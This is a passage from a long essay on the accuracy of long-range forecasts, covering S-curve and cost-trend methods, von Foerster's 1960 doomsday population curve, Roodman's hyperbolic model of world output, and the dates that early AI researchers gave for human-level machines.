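Because the bias is systematic, a forecaster can try to remove it. Wagenvoort's correction uses the growth rate and the amount of noise, both of which can be estimated from early data, to simulate many technologies with known ceilings. It then fits a curve to the early part of each simulation and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short. If they average 40% of the true ceilings, the forecaster divides the estimate for the real technology by 0.4. In simulations where the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median corrected estimate was almost exactly right,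 and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling.

The correction works only if the real data resemble the simulated data. Wagenvoort's main simulations had a noise level of 0.1, and performance was already worse at 0.2. The estimated noise level is 0.52 for solar power and 0.42 for electric cars' share of new sales, which has only 15 years of data. Wagenvoort rightly treats the corrected forecasts for both technologies as illustrations.

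Theodore Modis, who worked on the 35,000 fits, uses a simpler remedy. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis 2007) describes making several fits, usually giving extra weight to recent data in some of them, and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replies, fairly, that 18% was within the expected error, but this also shows how wide the expected error is.

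Modis also has to make choices that fitting a curve can't settle. For Microsoft, a forecaster could fit the curve to quarterly revenue, which assumes that the company will last, or to total revenue to date, which assumes that it will come and go like a product. The two forecasts were very different. Modis preferred the second and thought in 2007 that Microsoft's market might be half full, which on a logistic curve would mean that revenue was at its peak. Microsoft's annual revenue has since grown more than fivefold, before adjusting for inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. Its move into cloud computing may be such a change, but a forecast with this exception is very hard to prove wrong.

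Wagenvoort looked for regularities across technologies by collecting 120 historical growth trajectories, some of them centuries old. In most, growth was fastest a little below half the ceiling, and a single curve shape explained nearly 95% of the variation. This is good evidence that technologies spread in similar ways, but Wagenvoort kept only series that cover a complete S-curve. A forecaster partway through a curve doesn't know its ceiling and can't determine it from even the best-fitting shape.

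### Colour television and satellite television

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) tested its model on past sales of eleven products and produced good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak. It also included a long-range forecast that colour television sales would peak in 1968.

David Sarnoff, the chairman of the manufacturer RCA, predicted that up to 1.5 million colour television sets would be in use by the middle of 1956. Later that year no more than 75,000 were in use, according to Time's *Faded Rainbow* (1956). The boom came ten years later. *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966) estimated that output had risen by 80% in a year to about 4.6 million sets, and projected that growth would continue, to 6.5 to 7 million sets in 1967.

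Instead, growth stalled. Time's *Color TV* reported that dealers in 1967 blamed tight money, possible tax rises and above all the price of the sets, which manufacturers were starting to cut. The trade magazine Mart (1968) forecast sales of 6 million in 1968, less than Ward had projected for the year before. In January 1971, Television Digest (1971) forecast a market of nearly 6 million for that year, so the market had not grown in three years.

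Bass was therefore right about when the boom would end, but his model was less accurate about what followed. It predicted that sales would fall steadily after the peak. Colour sets instead kept selling well, overtook black-and-white ones in 1972, and were in two-thirds of American households in 1974, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan.

Satellite television is a cleaner success because the forecast came before any sales. In 1992 a team that included Bass used the model to predict subscriptions to DirecTV, which launched in 1994. *DIRECTV* describes the forecast as quite good over the five years to 1999. With no early sales to fit a curve to, the team asked potential customers whether they would subscribe and took the remaining numbers from similar products. The survey probably helped, because people who have not yet bought anything can provide information about the later part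 of the curve that early sales do not.

Sandberg and colleagues also recommend using knowledge from outside the data, and tested its value on a simulated curve with a ceiling of 1. From five noisy early points, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

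### Energy forecasts that missed in both directions

In the 1970s the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti fitted logistic curves to the shares of the world's energy that came from wood, coal, oil, natural gas and nuclear power. He knew the curves' ceiling in advance, because no share can exceed 100%. When a fuel's share F follows a logistic curve, log(F/(1 − F)) plotted against time is a straight line, and many decades of data lay very close to such lines. Marchetti extended the lines and predicted that coal would become a minor fuel around the end of the century, and that gas would overtake oil as the world's main source of energy.

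Neither happened. Coal's share stopped falling and later rose for a while as China built power stations, and coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy. Oil still supplies more than gas, and nuclear power grew much more slowly after the 1980s than the curves required. The dates were wrong even though the ceiling was known, because the rates at which one fuel replaced another changed. Marchetti was lighthearted about the method. When Modis suggested to him that anything that grows will fit a logistic, he replied that anything that "begins and ends an existence" will.

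Marchetti expected change too early, but the IEA expected solar power to grow more slowly than it did. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. Actual capacity passed that level in 2016, about 14 years early, and reached 1,852 gigawatts by 2024, according to the figures Wagenvoort uses. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth from 2009 to 2024 averaged 34%.

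Later editions repeated the error, projecting roughly level yearly installations while real installations kept climbing. The IEA's defence that its scenarios are not forecasts is reasonable for any one edition, but weaker after many years of errors in the same direction, particularly since governments and investors were using the figures to plan power stations and grids.

Wagenvoort suggests that the bias in fitted S-curves helps to explain why the IEA was so pessimistic. This bias can't explain much, because the IEA builds its scenarios from assumptions about policies, costs and demand rather than simply fitting a curve to past installations. Overly cautious assumptions about growth seem a more likely cause.

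More recent solar figures are far higher but still differ. The IEA's 2023 net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a climate target, puts capacity at 6,699 gigawatts in 2030, while Wagenvoort's corrected S-curve gives 9,035. Wagenvoort also used the patterns in the 120 trajectories to project solar electricity in 2050. The median is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 13 to 470, a 36-fold spread that reflects how little half a century of solar data reveals about the curve's ceiling.

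### How the error grows with the horizon

A forecaster can avoid ceilings by predicting a technology's cost, which often falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. This pattern generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied it in 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* They modeled the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*, which means that it falls by a fixed amount each year, the drift, plus or minus a random shock with a permanent effect.

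The simplest version, with independent shocks, shows why distant dates are so much harder. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and predicts the cost τ years ahead. If σ is the typical size of a shock, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is

σ · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The forecast error grows with the square root of time over short horizons, where the shocks matter more, and in proportion to time over long horizons, where the drift error matters more.

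Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by 0.1 a year, about 10%, with shocks of the same size, and the forecaster has five past changes to work with. The typical error in the forecast of log cost is 0.32 after five years and 1.0 after twenty. Dividing by the yearly fall of 0.1 gives the rough error in the date at which the technology becomes cheap enough, which is about three years for a milestone five years away and ten years for one twenty years away. With twenty past changes, the error for the twenty-year milestone drops to about six years. No amount of past data would bring it below about four and a half years, because of the shocks still to come.

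Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next. They tested their formula by *hindcasting*, or making forecasts from past dates with only the data available at the time. After they adjusted for each technology's noise and for the forecast horizon, the forecast errors for many technologies followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore attach a tested margin of error to a cost forecast, which few of the S-curve forecasts above had. The margin depends on the technology continuing to behave as it did before.

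Knowing more about why costs fall improves forecasts only a little. Wright's law links a technology's cost to the total amount companies have produced, since they learn by making it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law and found that Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

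## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In a logistic curve, growth gets harder as a population or a market fills up. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, argued that humanity had done the opposite for two thousand years, growing faster the more people there were. The paper fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had around 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

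An infinite population is impossible, so the forecast was wrong about the event as well as the date. The case matters because the curve fitted past population well and researchers have since used the same kind of growth to model the world economy.

### How a growing quantity can reach infinity

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles, but thought that people were different because they communicate. A large society can pool its inventions and act almost like a single player in a game against nature, so a bigger population should grow faster per head. As an equation:

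dy/dt = a · y^(1+b)

Here y is the population, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = a · y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and the population grows exponentially. If b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the population grows, which is called *hyperbolic* growth.

Suppose b is 1 and the population takes 64 years to double. It now grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 32 years, and later ones take 16, 8, 4 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 128 years. An exponential would need 64 years for every one of them and would never reach infinity. For any positive b, the solution is

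years to infinity = 1 / (b · g)

where g is the present growth rate. With b at 1, a population growing by 2% a year has 50 years left.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found the best-fitting curve:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.990

The power 0.990 is 1/b, so b is about 1.01. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The date was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the middle of that range and found Friday, November 13, which was also his birthday. The population scientist Joel Cohen says "It was a joke" in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

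The paper described its forecast as extending the record by only 4%, because it counted years from the birth of Christ and 2026 is not far beyond 1958 on that scale. The percentage is correct for the calendar but misleading about the population, which had to grow from about 3 billion to infinity in that last 4%. The curve also fails when extended backward. As the paper noted, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers thought the universe began.

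### How far a small error moves the date

Two population figures and a value of b are enough to fix the date of infinity:

years left after the second figure = years between the figures / ((second figure / first figure)^b − 1)

The world had 1 billion people in 1805 (Hart, 2026, *News just in*) and about 3 billion in 1960. The table shows how the date shifts if either b or the 1960 figure changes by 10%.

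| b | Population in 1960 (billions) | Years left after 1960 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 78 | 2038 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 92 | 2052 |
| 1.1 | 3.0 | 66 | 2026 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 91 | 2051 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 67 | 2027 |

Each change moves the date by between 10 and 14 years. Fitting the curve to 24 figures instead of two reduces the paper's margin to 5.5 years, because some of the error averages out. But the margin covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, and it is valid only if the growth law continues to hold.

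### Three decades of accuracy

Demographers disliked the paper. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Dorn's prediction was poor, because population stayed fairly close to the paper's curve until the 1990s.

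| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |

For most of this time the real population was above the forecast curve. Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above the curve in 1994, about halfway to the forecast date. Someone who shifted the curve earlier in time to match the 1974 population would have predicted infinite population in 2020 instead of 2026.

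By then the growth law had already stopped working. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the departure from hyperbolic growth even earlier, to about 1963. Population did not fall below the forecast curve for another thirty years, because the boom of the 1960s had put it ahead. The change was visible much earlier in the growth rate. By the formula above, the 1968 rate implied infinite population in 2015, and the 2020 rate implied it in about 2114.

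Population fell behind the forecast because birth rates fell. In 1960 women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year per thousand people. Hart's current figures are 2.2 children and 16 births. The population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. On the forecast curve, the second doubling would have taken only about 23 years. Hart cites projections of a maximum of about 10.3 billion people, reached late in the 21st century.

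Von Foerster's feedback loop needed each improvement in technology to produce more people. For most of history this happened, because better farming mainly fed more children. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have grown richer and had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but population no longer grew faster as a result.

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends with a call for people to halve the birth rate and have just over two children per family. People have since done almost exactly that. The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's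 "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

It is harder to tell how seriously von Foerster took the date. He had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print without ever admitting to a joke, according to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). It is fair to judge the curve, though not the exact day of 13 November, because the paper stated that it could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

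Other demographers objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the forecast curve doesn't reach a nine-month doubling time until the middle of 2025, when it already puts the world population at about 120 billion. A quantity that can't become infinite can still become enormous, and to argue that it won't, a critic needs a reason why growth will slow much earlier. In 1960 the good reason was that families might get smaller.

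### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied hyperbolic growth to the value of everything the world produces in a year, which he considered a better guide to humanity's capacity to innovate than population. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people each subsisting on $400 a year, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The early figures are very rough.

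Von Foerster's curve was smooth, whereas Roodman's model adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, so a plague or a lucky invention can alter later growth. Roodman fitted the model to the series and used it to simulate alternative histories. In a batch of twenty that started in 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. Over many simulations from that starting point, the median date for output to reach infinity was 1527.

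When the simulations start from 2019 instead, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is one in 10^69. Random shocks can shift the date by thousands of years in simulations that start in ancient times, but by only a decade or two in those that start in modern times, because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy. With output already at $73.6 trillion, modeled growth is fast and shocks have little time to accumulate. The range therefore depends heavily on the growth law being right, and Roodman acknowledges that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

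Infinite output is as impossible as infinite population, so a more useful milestone is *explosive growth*. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines this as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043. Standard extrapolations put growth at about 3% a year or less.

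Economic theory gives the model some support. Roodman describes an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because spending on research improves technology, and everyone can use a new idea at the same time.

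Textbook models avoid predicting infinite growth by a finite date because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of research spending. Robert Solow, who built the best known of these models, joked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and quite another to say it will do so before Christmas.

### What such fits can say about a date

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and comparing its simulations with the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was thus faster than earlier history suggested. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been lower than the model predicted.

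This changes the date a good deal. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion ten years before infinity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies a b of about 0.56. With that b, infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.4% in 2019. (The full model's median forecast for 2020 was 7%.) But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing only 3.7% a year. At that rate, the same formula puts infinity in about 2067.

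Growth has been slower still since then. The World Bank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* puts it at 2.7% in 2025, which would move the date to about 2091, although the Bank's measure of output differs from Roodman's. In its *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025), the Bank expected the 2020s to be the slowest decade since the 1960s. If growth stays at 2.7%, the date moves a year later every year. In the updated paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman still gives a median of 2047, while granting that a reasonable look at present conditions suggests growth of 2.5% or less.

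The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called von Foerster's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". That is a sensible warning about the population boom around 1960, but it is less convincing about the whole curve, which drew on two thousand years of accelerating growth. The last sixty years may be the exception to that longer trend.

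Roodman doesn't much defend his date either. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model stops working before that point, because new inventions take time to spread and people change their behaviour. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model exploded and then collapsed. He does defend the claims that long-run growth is unstable and that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

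This reply is good, and the population case supports it. Davidson argues that growth accelerated for 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all build on one another, and that growth in the richest countries then levelled off because families became smaller. If so, the feedback could return once something other than people did the research. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could do this by turning money into researchers, and the *AI 2027* scenario relies on a similar loop, in which AI speeds up AI research.

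Von Foerster could not predict from two thousand years of data when his feedback loop would break. Forecasters can't use data from the years since to predict when a new one will start, because that depends on how much of the research AI can do and how quickly it improves as a result, and world output data measures neither. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives no precise year and calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

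## The dates given by the first AI researchers

Hubbert could count barrels of oil and von Foerster could count people, but the first AI researchers had nothing comparable to measure. By the late 1950s they had a handful of programs that did surprising things, and they guessed from these how long the rest of the work would take.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a talk at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years.

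| Predicted for 1967 | Came true | Years too early |
|---|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1997 | 30 |
| a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1966, 1996 or 2026, depending on the reading | 0 to 59 |
| a computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | by the late 1990s, perhaps much sooner | at most about 30 |
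| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs | not yet | at least 59 |

Chess is easy to score, since Deep Blue's victory came after forty years instead of ten.

It is much harder to say when the theorem prediction came true, because the answer depends on what counts as discovering and what counts as important. In 1966 someone using an interactive program called SAM to prove a known theorem noticed that one of the program's equations settled a related open question. Beeson mentions this in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* but thinks the prediction came true in 1996. That year EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, that three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski had studied the problem. EQP ran for eight days and produced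 a fifteen-line proof. Beeson reasonably excludes the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, because mathematicians had already reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them.

Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, uses a stricter test, which requires a computer to both discover and prove a theorem that mathematicians accept as important. He found that none had. Taken literally, his test would exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's AI, Claude, found with a mathematician in November 2026, since Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859. That seems too demanding. But the forecast still needed a better milestone, because it was right on one reading and 59 years too early on another.

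Simon and Newell's prediction about music was easier to meet. By the time Beeson wrote, David Cope's programs were composing pieces that professors of music could not distinguish from works by Mozart or Bach, which is more than the prediction required. On a generous reading, the prediction had almost come true before Simon spoke. He told the audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the result "aesthetically interesting".

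Simon and Newell gave the same ten-year forecast for all four tasks, although the tasks had little in common. This suggests that ten years was a round number meaning "soon" rather than an estimate of the work each task involved.

### Dates for general intelligence

The talk also made a larger, undated prediction that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon later dated a similar prediction, writing that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. People usually date that line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for many early forecasts, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, and machines still could not do all human work in December 2026.

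Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep many jobs, including rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. But Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines' lead over them is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. The passage therefore qualifies his forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do. His list of the jobs that would last longest has proved much more accurate than his date.

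Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, gave vaguer dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s. By 2026 one could at least argue that the prediction had come true, which would make his date about thirty years too early.

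The most embarrassing quotation attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article was about a Stanford robot called Shakey. It misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and imagined Shakey exploring the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The quotation is therefore not reliable evidence of what Minsky believed. Darrach's claim that other researchers commonly said they would need fifteen years is no more reliable.

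I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or sometime between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start designing better machines and science would advance explosively. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, was 1994, give or take ten years. His expected date had moved sixteen years later in the eight years since 1962. Good was unusual in giving ranges, but both ended before either kind of machine existed.

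### Why ten years seemed enough

Simon did warn his audience that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples. One program could learn to distinguish the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played a fair game of checkers. The most impressive was the Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw. It searched for mathematical proofs using *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try, and proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic.

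Simon and Newell thought the Logic Theorist worked somewhat as people do, and that similar programs could therefore tackle other problems people solve by intuition. A few years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 theorems the Logic Theorist had been given in under five minutes. The theorems were easy for a computer, so the Logic Theorist's success with them was weak evidence that anyone had worked out how people think.

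Their view of chess changed just as quickly. In 1955 Newell examined the problem and found the necessary mechanisms so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work". The next year a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. In 1958, before their own chess program was fully debugged, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the problem-solving power they had predicted. In October 1960 their program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

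Early progress also misled researchers in machine translation. They built a mechanical dictionary by 1954 and solved many other problems in their first year, and many thought a working system was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, explained that the problems they had solved were numerous but "just the simplest ones". Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a system that worked well. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, so their early speed is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

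The founders also misjudged which problems were hard. Many believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, since chess is difficult for people and clever people are proud of playing it well. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, later described the mistake in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). He observed that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects, having practised for most of their waking life. Nobody notices the skill, so it seems simple. The Apollo computer could guide a spacecraft to the moon and back with equations and prepared routines, but Michie thought a trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

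Some researchers also suspected that existing hardware was nearly good enough. At a 1961 panel, Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. He also offered to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

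### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism of these forecasts at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in all four he found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". His clearest example was Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved simple geometry theorems. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

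Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common cause. People rely on three abilities that the programs of the time lacked:

- *Fringe consciousness* is a background awareness that draws a chess player to the part of the board that matters, where a program has to search through moves.
- People can separate what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, where a program resorts to trial and error.
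- People tolerate ambiguity, and use context to settle what a sentence means without listing every possible meaning.

He concluded that large areas of intelligence would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. If he was right, more work on the programs of the time would not bring the predicted machines closer, and dates extrapolated from those programs were poor evidence of when the machines would arrive.

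AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus or misrepresented him. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of reviving an old game of "generating curious arguments for and against Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. That verdict is fair for the programs of the 1960s. But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, which today's AI runs on, although Muehlhauser notes that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his day. And Deep Blue became good at chess mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, with nothing like fringe consciousness.

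Dreyfus did not offer a date of his own either. Someone who accepted his whole argument in 1965 would have known not to expect a chess champion in 1967, but would have had no idea whether one would take thirty years or three hundred.

It would also have been hard to know in advance that he deserved more trust than the experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares his report with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, at which leading researchers hoped to make significant progress on AI in one summer. The paper concludes that the Dartmouth forecast should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard, but was wildly wrong.

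Some experts were less optimistic. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the workshop, suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of machine, in which no single component has a simple function. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but little from simulated networks of nerve cells. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser guesses that after a week of serious reading in the 1960s, he would have been closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's.

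### The poll of 1972

By the early 1970s most people in the field seem to have been cautious. Michie's 1973 article includes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty years, and 42% more than fifty.

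Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median answer to the poll Michie reported at fifty years, or a date of 2022. Respondents in almost every survey since have given a shorter wait. The poll seems to have offered only about five options, so someone who expected a 35-year wait may have chosen 50. Michie explained very little about the method, and the research group AI Impacts (2015) could not establish whether he ran the poll himself.

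Even so, these mostly forgotten respondents did far better than the famous forecasters. The 27% were clearly too early. The median estimate of 2022 was also too early if "adult human level" means everything an adult can do, but by some looser definitions of AGI it was off by only a few years.

The poll came after fifteen years of slow progress, which no doubt made the answers more cautious. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, likewise described machines as "still remote" from human thought. Researchers may have had other reasons to sound cautious in public. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference on Lake Como where Michie, McCarthy and others discussed the risks of intelligent machines but said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their own work. Powell considers this claim disingenuous and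 partly a response to threats to their funding. Such threats are less likely to have affected the answers to a poll.

### Ninety-five predictions

The largest collection of early forecasts comes from the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of these 95 to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI was 50% likely if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a survey.

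The resulting dates often differ by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 forecasters, writing in very different decades, expected AI in 16 to 25 years. Someone who always expects AI in twenty years is following a habit rather than the evidence. Armstrong and Sotala mention a possible motive. A forecaster who says "twenty years" seems to be working on something important but will probably have moved on before anyone can check the forecast.

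They also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts might share the same biases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failures could only come from shorter-range forecasts. A forecast made in 1970 of AI by 2050 could not have failed by 2012.

A rival explanation of the dates is the *Maes-Garreau law*, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named in 2007. It holds that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases. The predicted date fell within five years of the expected death in only 12 of these, or 22%. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17% would fall in that window by chance, so the law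 has very little support. It also fits badly with the habit of predicting AI in twenty years, since a 35-year-old who does so expects it at 55, with decades still to live.

Armstrong and Sotala have a good explanation of why experts might predict AI's arrival badly. Experts become accurate when they get quick feedback on repeated judgements, and AI forecasters had no such feedback because human-level AI had never arrived. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish *grind*, progress that comes from a lot of predictable work, from *insight*, which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well, but insight is harder to forecast. They ask, for example, how anyone could estimate when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters assumed that AI needed only grind and would arrive once computers were fast enough, but they didn't show that no new insights were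 needed.

### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Of the 62 forecasts it classed as expert, 34% put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert forecasts. The 2014 paper repeated the finding, and readers could easily conclude that AI researchers knew nothing useful about when AI would arrive.

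The comparison was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that "expert authority", a column in the public spreadsheet, was one of eight labels for how a forecaster had reached a prediction, and that no column recorded who was an expert. Experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts both received the label, but experts who gave an argument did not. Exactly 62 forecasts had the label, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

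Good and four other forecasters therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the journalist who had infuriated Minsky, as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual occupations. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

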